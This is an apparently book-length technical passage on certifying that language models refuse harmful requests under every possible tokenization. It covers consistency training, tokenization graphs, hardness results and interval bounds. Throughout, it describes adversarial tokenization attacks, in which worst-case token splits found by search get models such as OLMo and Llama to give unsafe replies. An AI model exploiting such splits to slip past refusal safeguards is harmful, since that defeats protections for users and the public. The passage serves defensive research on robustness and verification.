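A model that does well on English prompts may do much worse in another language. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, not refusal, in 27 languages. Under random tokenizations, Gemma 3 12B lost on average 9.9% of its canonical score, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8%. Losses tended to be larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Longer token sequences are only part of the cause. On a set of science questions, tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 66.9% to 62.5% in Hindi, but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English.

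The study also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on English questions, using 30 differently tokenized copies of each. Average accuracy on random tokenizations across all the languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8%. Accuracy on canonical tokenizations rose more, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the gap widened from 6.5 to 7.0 points. Training on 30 identical canonical copies brought accuracy on random tokenizations to 73.7%, so varying the tokenization added about one point. An English training set may therefore do little for refusal in other languages, and a tester should check each language the certificate is meant to cover.

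Some languages appear to have few enough tokenizations per sentence to check them all. By the study's count, a Gujarati sentence has an average of about 10^1.1, or 13, tokenizations under Qwen3's tokenizer and about 10^60 under Gemma 3's. Many Armenian sentences have only one under Qwen3's. If these counts were complete, a verifier could prove refusal for a typical Gujarati request by running the model about 13 times.

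However, the counts probably leave out tokens that hold only part of a character. Qwen3's vocabulary includes a token for every byte, and UTF-8 stores an Armenian letter in two bytes. If a letter has its own token, a caller can also send it as two single-byte tokens, so each such letter doubles the number of tokenizations. A sentence with 100 such letters has at least 2^100 tokenizations. A verifier has to count by bytes before relying on a complete check.

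### Consistency training

When tests find failures, the developer can retrain the model to treat every tokenization of a prompt as it already treats the canonical one. Wolf and colleagues call this consistency training. It uses no human-written refusals and no labels that mark prompts as harmful, because the model's own canonical behavior is the target. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Make two copies of the model. One is the reference, whose weights stay fixed. Training changes only the other copy, the student.
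2. Give the reference a prompt in canonical tokens and let it write a reply of up to 128 tokens. For a harmful prompt, this is normally a refusal.
3. Draw eight tokenizations of the prompt at random, with equal probability for every member of T(x). Keep the chat template and the reply canonical.
4. Run the student on each of these tokenizations and on the canonical one, followed each time by the reference's reply. At every position in the reply, compare the student's next-token probabilities with those of the reference.
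5. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the differences, then repeat with another prompt.

With the toy tokenizer from earlier, the reference might read [p, enguin] and the student [peng, uin], and both would then predict the same reply token by token. Let c be the canonical prompt, y the reply, and t the tokenization that the student reads. The difference between the two copies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the positions j of the reply:

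d(t) = Σⱼ KL( p_ref(· | c, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | t, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) )

The loss averages three of these terms: d(c) and the two largest from the eight random tokenizations. Including d(c) keeps the student's behavior on the canonical tokenization from drifting. Using only the two largest mainly saves computation, since training on all eight left the same share of unsafe replies.

The method extends the model's canonical behavior to other tokenizations, so if the reference complies with a harmful request in canonical tokens, the student learns to comply under the other tokenizations as well. A developer should therefore first confirm that the model refuses the canonical version of each training request.

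Two propositions explain why only the prompt changes. Suppose training also retokenized the reply, choosing each tokenization t of a reply x with probability q(t | x). Wolf and colleagues prove that the average loss is then

E[−log P(x)] + E[H(q(· | x))] + E[KL(q(· | x) ‖ P(· | x))].

The first term is the loss from predicting the text. The second is the entropy of the random tokenization, which no model can avoid because the text is divided at random. If the reply were "penguin" and all 22 toy tokenizations were equally likely, this term would add ln 22, or about 3.1 nats. The third term disappears only when the model reproduces q, which requires it to write non-canonical tokens.

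StochasTok, an earlier method, splits tokens at random in both prompt and reply. In experiments, enough splitting reduced unsafe replies under search to 4.5%, but 42% of the tokens the model then wrote were non-canonical. That share stayed below 0.1% when only the prompt was split. A model trained on split replies would be hard to certify in an agent system that reuses sampled token IDs, because the text around later requests would contain many non-canonical tokens.

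The other proposition concerns retokenizing the prompt alone. The random tokenization depends only on the prompt's text, so it adds no information about the correct reply. The lowest possible average loss is therefore the same as for canonical training, namely H(X | Z), the uncertainty about the reply X that remains once the prompt Z is known. In principle, a model can become invariant to the tokenization of its prompts without predicting replies less accurately. Canonical training doesn't push the model toward this invariance, because it constrains the model's behavior on only one tokenization in T(Z).

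### What the training needs

Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo 2 on 5,600 prompts, a little over a quarter of them harmful. On 200 harmful requests that were not in the training set, unsafe replies under worst-case search fell from 40.0% to 2.0%. Other versions of the training did much less:

| Training | Average prompt length, relative to canonical | Harmful prompts included | Unsafe replies under search |
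|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40.0% |
| Similar loss, canonical prompts only | 1.00 | Yes | 32.5% |
| Consistency training | 3.62 | No | 31.5% |
| Consistency training | 1.28 | Yes | 16.5% |
| Consistency training | 3.62 | Yes | 2.0% |

Deep retokenization matters because worst-case tokenizations tend to be deep. Training also needs harmful prompts, which is more surprising because the method doesn't label them as harmful. Training on benign prompts alone removed about three quarters of the distance between the model's final-layer activations for retokenized harmful prompts and for their canonical versions. But refusal-probe accuracy under attack barely rose, from 0.317 to 0.333, whereas training on both kinds of prompt raised it to 0.921. A developer therefore can't infer from similar activations that refusal has carried over to retokenized prompts. Training on harmful prompts alone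 produced a model that refused 46.5% of benign instructions.

The training also needs many different prompts. On Llama 3.2 3B, Wolf and colleagues cut the set of prompts to an eighth and drew eight times as many tokenizations of each to compensate. When they sampled replies at random instead of always taking the most probable token, unsafe replies under search rose from 2.2% to 20.6%. With the smaller set and no extra tokenizations, the rate was 6.0%.

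All these tests used a new search against each retrained model. Reusing the tokenizations that failed on the original model would be easier but would overstate the improvement. After consistency training, the refusal probe correctly classified 100% of harmful prompts on the reused tokenizations, but 92.1% on tokenizations found by searching against the retrained model.

Testing should also come after the last change to the weights. Fine-tuning on benign, canonically tokenized instructions raised OLMo's rate of unsafe replies under search from 40.0% to 50.0%, even though none of the training examples concerned safety.

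### What the training costs

Every model lost some ability. The table shows changes in percentage points on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (grade-school math) and IFEval (instructions whose requirements a program can check). The last column shows how often each model refused safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful requests.

| Model | Unsafe replies under search | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | Safe prompts refused |
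|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 40.0% → 2.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 | 6.5% → 6.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.0% → 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 | 6.2% → 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.5% → 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 | 6.5% → 5.2% |

The losses are modest for OLMo but large for the two smaller models, especially in following instructions. The proposition about retokenized prompts doesn't rule this out, because it describes the best possible model, which 700 steps of training on a limited set of prompts may not produce.

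Another version of the method compares internal activations at the end of the prompt instead of output probabilities. It worked about as well against the search on OLMo and better on Gemma, where unsafe replies fell to 4.0%. But it lowered Gemma's GSM8K score by 54.1 points and Llama's MMLU score by 29.3 points. About a fifth of Llama's replies under attack became degenerate text, such as a single repeated token. Wolf and colleagues reasonably don't count such replies as unsafe, but nobody would want to deploy a model that produces them so often.

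A developer could instead fine-tune on retokenized prompts with fixed answers, using existing answers for benign prompts and refusals for harmful ones. This also brought OLMo's unsafe replies down to 2.0%, but it lost more than consistency training on all three benchmarks, including 12.8 points on GSM8K. It also made the model refuse 23.5% of the safe prompts in one run, and 9.2% and 11.0% in two further runs.

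The results of consistency training also vary between runs. After three runs that differed only in random seed, the models still gave unsafe replies to 1.0%, 2.0% and 3.0% of requests. With the version that compares activations, the rate ranged from 1.0% to 8.0%. Refusal of safe prompts varied by a factor of two to three. A developer can train several models and try to certify the most promising one, but the certificate would apply only to that model's weights, and another run of the same recipe might not pass.

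Consistency training may also remove some benefits of non-canonical input. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of ten-digit numbers from the right instead of the left, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. A model trained to imitate its canonical behavior on such prompts would learn to give the less accurate answers. To preserve this ability, a developer could leave arithmetic out of the training prompts, but training on other prompts may still affect arithmetic in the same way.

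### Training on random tokenizations

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested a simpler approach, in which the model learns a task from randomly tokenized examples without a reference copy. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on multiple-choice spelling questions, such as which of four words has the most b's. After fine-tuning on canonically tokenized questions, the model answered 94% correctly under canonical tokenization and about 64% under random tokenizations. They then searched for a tokenization of each question that the model would get wrong. The search succeeded for most questions, and accuracy fell to 6.1%, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

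Fine-tuning on random tokenizations helped a great deal, and the best variant shown kept 69.6% under the same search. The variants differ in which tokenizations they can produce and how evenly they sample them. StochasTok repeatedly splits a token into two smaller ones, so it can't turn "revolution" into [re, vol, ution] when neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. The best variant, Uniform-K, draws evenly from all tokenizations at a chosen distance from the canonical one, including those with tokens that cross canonical boundaries, like [peng, uin] in the toy example. Steger and colleagues tested the two differences separately and found that wider coverage explains the improvement. Sampling more evenly from the same set brought no significant gain.

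Random testing would have missed most of the remaining weakness. Uniform-K models trained with moderate or heavy splitting did about as well on random tokenizations as on canonical ones, with changes of −0.6 and +2.8 points. A tester who saw only those figures might conclude that tokenization didn't affect the models, but a search could still find tokenizations that made them fail on many questions.

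The tokenization of the surrounding text also matters. Steger and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B five solved examples before each question, without changing its weights. Under worst-case search, accuracy was 18.8% when the examples had canonical tokenizations and up to 51.0% when they had random ones. The experiment used spelling questions, but a refusal margin could also depend on how its context is tokenized.

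Random tokenization harms a model more when it starts in pretraining, where the model also has to predict the split tokens. A small model that Steger and colleagues pretrained this way had a perplexity of 53.1 on canonical text, compared with 29.8 after canonical pretraining. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The increase is expected from the proposition about retokenized replies. Steger and colleagues also derive a bound on how far retokenization can move the output of a one-layer model, but the 69.6% comes from testing and is not guaranteed.

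### Why a low failure rate is not a certificate

A rate of 2.0% on 200 requests means that the search found unsafe replies to about four of them. It examined only a tiny part of the tokenizations of the other 196, so any of those requests could still have a failing tokenization. The number of requests with a failure is therefore at least 4 and at most 200. Further testing can only raise the lower bound. To reduce the upper bound, a verifier has to prove refusal for individual requests. If it certified 150 of them, at most 50 could still have a failure.

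Stronger searches find more failures. Steger and colleagues tested a small model on a second set of spelling questions, and it answered 73% correctly in canonical form. Its accuracy on the same questions fell to 27% under one search setting and 9% under a harder one. An easy setting can also hide differences between models. On Llama 3.2 1B, the random training methods looked equally good in the easiest setting, and the advantage of wider coverage appeared only in harder ones.

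A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. Wolf and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.2 3B that gave no unsafe replies to any of the 200 requests when it always chose the most probable token. When they sampled its replies instead, 1.8% were unsafe. On 50 harmful requests from a different collection, the search found unsafe replies to two, again with the most probable tokens. Failures can also return in a new context. When they placed requests inside a jailbreak prompt, text designed to stop a model from refusing, consistency-trained OLMo gave unsafe replies to 16.0% of them in canonical form and 23.7% under search.

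Measured agreement between tokenizations can't replace an invariance certificate either. On held-out harmful prompts, consistency training reduced the average divergence between Llama's predictions after canonical and random tokenizations from about 0.205 nats to about 0.006. The example in the first section required a divergence of at most 0.005 nats at the first reply token for every tokenization. Even an average below 0.005 over random draws would not show that every tokenization meets that limit.

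Retraining may still make a proof easier. If it raises the smallest refusal margin, a verifier can certify refusal with a looser bound. The rates of unsafe replies don't show how much that margin has grown, because they depend only on the number of failures, not on how close the other tokenizations came to the threshold.

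## Representing and searching every tokenization of a string

To prove refusal for all of T(x), a verifier must first store that set without listing its members. A small graph can do this for any string, and for some simple refusal scores it also gives the exact worst case, which is the lowest score over T(x). Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, don't have such simple refusal scores, and no known method finds the exact minimum quickly for every model.

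### Building the graph

The tokenization graph has one node for each position in the string and one edge for each token that fits there. A program can build it in three steps:

1. Number the positions from 0 (the start) to n (the end), where n is the length of the string in bytes.
2. At each position, look up every stretch of the string that starts there and is no longer than the longest token in the vocabulary.
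3. Whenever a stretch is a token, draw an edge from its start to its end and label the edge with the token.

For the string "cats" and the vocabulary {c, a, t, s, at, cat, cats}, the result has five nodes and seven edges:

```
0 ---c--> 1 ---a--> 2 ---t--> 3 ---s--> 4
          1 -------at-------> 3
0 ------------cat-----------> 3
0 -----------------cats---------------> 4
```

Every path from 0 to 4 spells "cats", and every tokenization of "cats" is one of these paths. The four paths are [c, a, t, s], [c, at, s], [cat, s] and [cats]. The construction does not use the tokenizer's merge rules, so the graph for "penguin" in the earlier example also includes [peng, uin].

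The graph stays small because paths share edges. If the longest token has L bytes, at most L edges leave each node, so the graph has at most nL edges. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) gives L as 16 for Llama 2. The abstract with more than 10^267 tokenizations is about 1,200 characters long, so its graph has at most about 20,000 edges. By contrast, Steger and colleagues note that a tree with a separate branch for every tokenization can grow in proportion to 2^(n−1), the number of ways to cut a string of n characters if every piece is a token.

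Geh and colleagues call the graph a multi-valued decision diagram. Pohl and colleagues call it a lattice and build it with finite automata, simple machines that accept or reject sequences. This approach is more complex, but it makes restrictions easy to add. For example, to keep only tokenizations with at most 50 tokens, they combine the lattice with a second automaton that accepts any sequence of up to 50 tokens.

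For a proof, the graph must include every edge that an attacker could use. Positions must count bytes rather than characters, or the graph will miss tokenizations that split a letter like "é". If a string has more than one token ID, as "q" does in Gemma 2, each ID needs its own parallel edge. Control tokens need edges unless the service blocks them inside messages.

### Counting and sampling

The graph makes it easy to count the tokenizations. Let N(i) be the number of paths from node i to the end. At the end itself N is 1, and at any other node it is the sum of N over the edges that leave the node, each taken at the node where the edge arrives. Working backward through "cats":

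```
N(4) = 1
N(3) = N(4)               = 1
N(2) = N(3)               = 1
N(1) = N(2) + N(3)        = 2
N(0) = N(1) + N(3) + N(4) = 4
```

The program visits each edge once, so counting takes time proportional to the size of the graph, however many paths there are. For "penguin" and the toy tokenizer from the first section, a graph with 8 nodes and 15 edges represents all 22 tokenizations.

The same counts allow uniform sampling. Pohl and colleagues number the paths from 1 to N(0), draw a number at random, and follow the path with that number. In "cats", paths 1 and 2 start with "c", path 3 starts with "cat", and path 4 is "cats". If the draw is 2, the path starts with "c" and takes the second of the two ways on from node 1, which gives [c, at, s]. Drawing distinct numbers avoids repeats. On an ordinary processor, Pohl and colleagues drew 10,000 different tokenizations of a 300-letter sentence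 in just under a second. Running the model therefore takes up nearly all the time in a random test.

Simpler methods do not draw tokenizations uniformly. Choosing evenly among the edges at each node would select [cats] and [cat, s] a third of the time each, and the other two tokenizations a sixth each. BPE-dropout, a common method that skips merge rules at random, is much more uneven. Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki (2024), in *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization*, applied it to the word "tokenization" with a 10% chance of skipping each merge, and 97.77% of the draws were [to, ken, ization]. The first section's limit on the share of tokenizations that fail after 10,000 refusals in a row assumes uniform draws, so it does not apply to tests that use BPE-dropout.

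Uniform draws tend to be long because most paths consist of short tokens, which is why the uniformly drawn prompts in consistency training averaged 3.62 times their canonical length. A tester who wants tokenizations with a particular number of tokens can count paths separately by length, with N(i, k) as the number of paths from node i that use exactly k tokens. The string "cats" has one path of each length from one to four tokens. Steger and colleagues used this kind of graph for their Uniform-K training, and they state that building it takes no more operations than the square of the string's length times the vocabulary size.

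### When the worst case is easy to find

Counting and sampling tokenizations can be done without the model, but certification requires finding the lowest refusal score of any tokenization. How hard that is depends on how the score is computed.

Suppose the score is a sum of fixed token weights. Let c, a, t, s and at each have weight 1, cat weight 2 and cats weight 3. The lowest score is then the length of the shortest path through the graph, with weights as distances. If M(i) is the lowest total weight from node i to the end, the calculation follows the same pattern as the count, with a minimum in place of the sum:

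```
M(4) = 0
M(3) = 1 + M(4)                            = 1
M(2) = 1 + M(3)                            = 2
M(1) = min(1 + M(2), 1 + M(3))             = min(3, 2)    = 2
M(0) = min(1 + M(1), 2 + M(3), 3 + M(4))   = min(3, 3, 3) = 3
```

The minimum is 3, so a threshold of 2 is certified with a margin of 1. Listing the four totals confirms this minimum, since [c, a, t, s] scores 4 and the other three score 3. The bound is exact, but the interval bounds in the next section can be loose even on this example. Negative weights are not a problem because every edge leads forward, so no path can loop.

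Some real systems have scores of this form. A simple prompt filter might add up a weight for each token and block the prompt if the total is high enough. An operator who puts such a filter in front of an endpoint that accepts token IDs could certify in milliseconds that the filter blocks every tokenization of a given request. The unigram tokenizer in Kudo's *Subword Regularization* (2018) also scores tokenizations this way. It multiplies the tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of a tokenization's probability is a sum of token weights. Kudo finds the most probable tokenizations in time proportional to the length of the text, and uses a related two-pass method to sample exactly from all possible tokenizations.

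### Scores that depend on neighboring tokens

The method still works if the score also depends on pairs of adjacent tokens, but it needs a larger graph. Suppose the weights stay the same and the score drops by 2 whenever "s" directly follows "at". The score of [c, at, s] then falls from 3 to 1, so it no longer meets the threshold of 2.

The original graph can miss this. Working forward, the partial paths [c, at] and [cat] both arrive at node 3 with a total of 2, and a shortest-path program keeps only one of them. If it keeps [cat], it adds 1 for "s", reports a minimum of 3 and certifies a false claim. To avoid this error, the program has to keep a separate copy of each node for every token that can arrive there:

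```
after c     (position 1)   1
after a     (position 2)   1 + 1 = 2
after t     (position 3)   2 + 1 = 3
after at    (position 3)   1 + 1 = 2
after cat   (position 3)   2
after s     (position 4)   min(3 + 1, 2 + 1 − 2, 2 + 1) = 1
after cats  (position 4)   3
```

The lowest value at position 4 is 1, and tracing it back gives the counterexample [c, at, s]. Geh and colleagues point out that a modified graph of this kind can be used to find the most probable tokenization under a bigram model, in which each token's probability depends only on the previous token.

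A score that depends on the last k tokens needs a separate copy of each node for every possible series of k tokens ending there. If tokens are at most L bytes long, that is up to L^k copies per node. For a 100-byte string with L = 16, the total is up to 1,600 copies when k is 1 and up to about 100 million when k is 5.

In a transformer, k is effectively the whole prompt. Each layer uses attention, which updates a token's vector with a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens before it, and the weights also depend on those tokens. The model therefore computes a different vector for the "s" in "cats" after [c, a, t], [c, at] and [cat]. The position of "s" also differs, since it is the fourth, third and second token respectively. Models use these positions, so the number of earlier tokens affects even the template tokens after the message.

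So none of the three partial paths can be discarded at node 3. They also have no partial scores to compare, because the model computes the refusal score only once, after the last token of the prompt. Keeping every prefix separate turns the graph back into a tree, which has 10 nodes for "cats" and an astronomical number for a paragraph. A recurrent network summarizes the prefix in a fixed-size vector, which a later section uses for a different kind of recursion, but a transformer stores separate vectors for every token it has read.

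### What it costs to try them all

A verifier can always run the model on every tokenization. This gives the exact minimum and is the best method for short strings. For "Tokens" under the Llama 2 vocabulary, it takes 52 forward passes.

Scoring every tokenization quickly takes too long as strings get longer. If a 1,200-character string has more than 10^267 tokenizations, the number grows on average by slightly more than a factor of ten for every five characters. The table uses this rate for the three longer texts and assumes a verifier that scores 1,000 tokenizations per second.

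| Text | Tokenizations | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| "Tokens" | 52 | 0.05 seconds |
| A phrase of 20 characters | About 10^4 | 10 seconds |
| A sentence of 50 characters | About 10^10 | 4 months |
| A sentence of 100 characters | About 10^20 | 3 billion years |

A million such verifiers running in parallel would still need about 3,000 years for the 100-character sentence. Processing shared prefixes only once reduces the work by at most a factor of about the prompt's length, because the model must still process at least the template tokens after the message separately for each tokenization. Enumeration is therefore practical only for very short requests, and most harmful requests are full sentences.

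### Branch and bound

Branch and bound searches a tree without visiting all of it. The program extends partial solutions step by step and drops one as soon as it can show that no completion of it matters. Geh and colleagues used it to look for a string's most probable tokenization, the one the model is most likely to generate. The initial value to beat was the probability of the canonical tokenization. Each added token multiplies the probability of a partial tokenization by a number below 1, so it can only fall. Once it falls below the value to beat, the program can drop every tokenization that starts that way.

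They ran the search on an 18-word sentence, adding words gradually, with models of three architectures and a one-hour limit. If time ran out, the program returned the best tokenization it had found. The search time grew exponentially with the number of characters, so the method soon became impractical for longer strings. In every run, the best candidate was the canonical tokenization.

That result does not hold for all strings. Gemma's canonical tokenization of " tongueless", with its leading space, is [ tong, uel, ess], but the model gives it 47.4% of the string's total probability and gives [ tongue, less] 51.8%. For "Hypnopaturist", the canonical [Hyp, nop, atu, rist] gets only 0.04%, while [Hyp, no, patu, rist] gets 99.48%. A verifier therefore can't assume that the canonical tokenization is the most probable, and the failures in the previous section show that it is often not the worst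 case for refusal.

Searching for the lowest refusal score this way is harder because the same rule for dropping branches doesn't work. The probability of a partial path, which the model computes anyway, is an upper limit on the probability of every completion. The refusal score has no such limit, so a partial path that seems safe may have a completion on which the model complies.

A verifier could still use branch and bound if some other method gave a lower bound on the score for all completions of a partial path. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the lower bound for tokenizations of "cats" that start with [c] is 2.5. The verifier could then drop that branch, which contains two of the four tokenizations, and run the model only on [cat, s] and [cats]. If both scored above 2, the certificate would be complete and correct. If the bound for the branch were 1.5 instead, the verifier would have to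 split it into [c, a] and [c, at] and bound each separately. Tight bounds can settle very large branches at once, but if the bounds are loose, the verifier has to keep splitting branches until it is back to enumerating tokenizations.

### Why finding the most probable tokenization is hard

Geh and colleagues also proved that their search problem is hard in general, because deciding whether any tokenization of a string has a probability above a given number is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proof of a yes answer can be checked in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every other problem in NP.

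The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT has n variables that can be true or false, and K clauses. Each clause joins up to three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. Geh and colleagues turn any such instance into a string, a vocabulary and a model:

1. The string is "abc" repeated n times, followed by K copies of "d".
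2. The vocabulary is {a, bc, ab, c, d}. Each "abc" has two tokenizations, where [a, bc] means that its variable is true and [ab, c] that it is false. The string therefore has 2^n tokenizations, one for each assignment.
3. The model gives the "abc" part the same probability in every tokenization, namely 0.45 × 0.9 for each block.
4. When the model reaches the k-th "d", its prediction depends on the earlier tokens. If they satisfy clause k, "d" has probability 0.9, and otherwise much less.

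A tokenization that satisfies every clause has probability 0.45^n × 0.9^(n+K), and one that violates any clause has less than half that probability. Finding out whether any tokenization exceeds half that value therefore solves the 3-SAT instance.

For example, with two variables A and B, the clauses "A or B" and "not A or not B" together require exactly one variable to be true. The string is "abcabcdd", and the halfway mark is about 0.066.

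| Tokenization | A | B | Clauses satisfied | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [a, bc, a, bc, d, d] | True | True | Only the first | Below 0.066 |
| [a, bc, ab, c, d, d] | True | False | Both | 0.133 |
| [ab, c, a, bc, d, d] | False | True | Both | 0.133 |
| [ab, c, ab, c, d, d] | False | False | Only the second | Below 0.066 |

The shortest-path method fails here for the same reason as before. After the second "abc", all four partial paths meet at one node with equal probability, and which one is best depends on the tokens chosen at the start of the string.

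Geh and colleagues also proved that computing a string's total probability, summed over all its tokenizations, is #P-hard. The class #P consists of problems that ask how many solutions exist, which are at least as hard as asking whether one exists. The proof uses the same string with different probabilities, so that each satisfying tokenization contributes almost the same amount and all the others together contribute almost nothing. In the example, dividing the sum by 0.405² gives about 1.9, which rounds to the correct count of 2.

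A refusal certificate requires a minimum over tokenizations rather than a sum, so the result about sums matters less here. That result does suggest that computing the exact share of tokenizations that fail is also hard in general, although random sampling can estimate that share well.

### Whether the proof carries over to refusal

The theorem is about the probability the model assigns to the string, but a small change to the construction extends it to refusal. The string stays the same, and the new model reads the whole prompt before checking the clauses. If the tokens encode an assignment that satisfies every clause, the model gives refusal openers a probability of 1%, and otherwise 99%. With a threshold of 0, a failing tokenization exists exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution. One forward pass is enough to check a proposed failure, so finding failures is also NP-complete. A real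 vocabulary has a token for every byte, so it would also allow [a, b, c], but the model can be built to refuse any tokenization with a separate "b".

The same construction limits how tight a fast method's lower bound can be. In log-odds, 99% is a score of about 4.6 and 1% is about −4.6. A fast method whose lower bound was always within 9 of the true minimum could tell the two cases apart, and so solve 3-SAT. So if no fast method for 3-SAT exists, every fast method must give loose bounds for some models. A verifier can still be fast and sound, but it will return no verdict for some models that refuse every tokenization.

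The hard cases, however, are all constructed models, each designed to check the clauses of one 3-SAT instance. Geh and colleagues assume that the class of language models includes every possible distribution over token sequences, and that a program can compute each model's probabilities in polynomial time. Certifying Llama 3 involves a single model with fixed weights, trained to predict text and refuse harmful requests. The theorem does not show that this model's refusal score is hard to minimize.

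Trained models might be easier to verify if splitting a token changed the score by a small and predictable amount, because a verifier could then settle large branches with simple bounds. But the evidence in the previous section is not very encouraging. A single split could change the score by many times the typical amount, and the effect of later splits often depended on earlier ones. The branch-and-bound runs used trained models and still grew exponentially. This shows that one method scales badly on these models, but doesn't prove that every method must.

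### What hardness means after October 2026

NP-completeness rules out a fast method that works for all models only if P is not equal to NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, many of them on theoretical computer science. The next day, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that none of these results brought the question closer to an answer.

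Until that month, many researchers would have made a stronger claim based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. The string in the reduction has only 3n + K characters, and a known technique reduces hard instances to ones in which K is proportional to n. Under ETH, finding the most probable tokenization or finding a refusal failure would therefore take time exponential in the length of the string.

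ETH is false. In late October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that decides whether a formula with n variables and m clauses has a solution, and counts the solutions, for any fixed limit on the size of a clause. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. The algorithm also counts solutions, which removes the support for the argument that summing over tokenizations takes exponential time. Both results have proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

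The reduction therefore no longer supports the claim that exact certification needs exponential time. But the refutation doesn't provide a faster way to certify, and as Fortnow points out, statements derived from ETH may still be true. The reduction turns 3-SAT instances into tokenization problems, but to use the new algorithms, a verifier would have to do the reverse and write the model's entire computation as a 3-SAT formula.

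Such a formula would be enormous. A model with 7 billion weights performs billions of multiplications for every token, so a direct translation would need at least billions of variables. Fortnow says the new algorithm doesn't help with the traveling salesman problem for the same reason, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A 100-byte request has only 99 places where a token boundary can fall, so it has at most 2^99 tokenizations if each piece of text has a single ID. Trying them all would be far quicker than running an algorithm whose running time is only slightly below exponential in billions of variables.

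The new algorithm is no use for small formulas either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters when it starts to beat exhaustive search. The version with the best running time tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### What queries alone can prove

Another limit applies to a verifier that can only query the model by sending a tokenization of x and receiving its refusal score. This limit doesn't depend on P versus NP or any other unproved hypothesis. The following argument adapts a standard one about searching an unordered list, though none of the works cited here makes it for refusal.

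Suppose the model refuses every tokenization, and the verifier has queried all of them except one, t*. A second model could give the same scores on all the queried tokenizations but comply on t*. The verifier would see the same answers from both models, so it would have to reach the same verdict on both. If it certified the first, it would also wrongly certify the second. A sound verifier must therefore query t* before certifying the first model. The same reasoning applies to every other tokenization, so it must query all of T(x).

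A model's refusal of "cats" when tokenized as [c, a, t, s], [c, at, s] and [cat, s] does not show that it will refuse [cats]. Checking every tokenization of a 100-character request individually would take about 10^20 queries.

A verifier that makes random choices and accepts a small chance of error still has to query nearly every tokenization. Let N be the number of tokenizations, and suppose the second model fails on one of them, chosen at random. A verifier that makes q queries finds the failure with probability at most q/N. To certify safe models at least 95% of the time and wrongly certify a failing one at most 0.1% of the time, it must query at least 94.9% of the tokenizations. Sampling can still support probabilistic claims about a different quantity, such as an average over tokenizations.

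The argument assumes that the verifier has no other information about the model. If it also had a guarantee that splitting one token never lowers the score by more than 0.5, then a score of 3 on one tokenization would show that every tokenization made by splitting one of its tokens scores at least 2.5. This would rule out the second model in the argument unless that model obeyed the same limit. The limit would have to come from the model's weights and architecture, because queries can't establish it without covering every tokenization. Any untested split might break it.

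An exact certificate for anything longer than a phrase must therefore use the model's internals. If a company lets outside auditors query its model but not inspect the weights, the auditors can't produce an exact certificate for a typical harmful request with any practical number of queries. They could disprove the claim of refusal by finding a failure, but to prove it they would need the weights, or a proof they can check from someone who has the weights.

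## Extending interval bounds from synonyms and typos

A verifier with access to a model's weights can bound the refusal score for many tokenizations at once. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which replaces each number inside the model with a range that is certain to contain it. In 2019 two research groups applied it to text, to prove that a classifier keeps its answer when someone swaps words for synonyms or mistypes a few letters. Tokenizations pose a similar problem, because a few choices at each place produce an enormous number of inputs. But tokenizations also vary in length, and each choice of token restricts the next one, which the methods built for synonyms and typos don't account for.

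### How interval bounds work

A model first converts each word or token into a vector, its embedding. Let S be the set of words allowed at one place in the text, including the original, and let φ(w) be the embedding of word w. The smallest box that contains all these embeddings has the following limits in each coordinate j:

ℓⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S.

The verifier then pushes the box through the network one operation at a time. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant. If one of its outputs is a·z + b, and each input zⱼ lies between ℓⱼ and uⱼ, the output lies between μ − r and μ + r, where

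μ = a·(ℓ + u)/2 + b and r = |a|·(u − ℓ)/2.

Here |a| is the list of the weights' absolute values. An activation function σ that never decreases, such as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), turns the range [ℓ, u] into [σ(ℓ), σ(u)].

Suppose the allowed words are "big", with embedding (1, 2), and "large", with embedding (2, 1), and a tiny network computes

```
h1 = x1 + x2
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
score = h1 − h2
```

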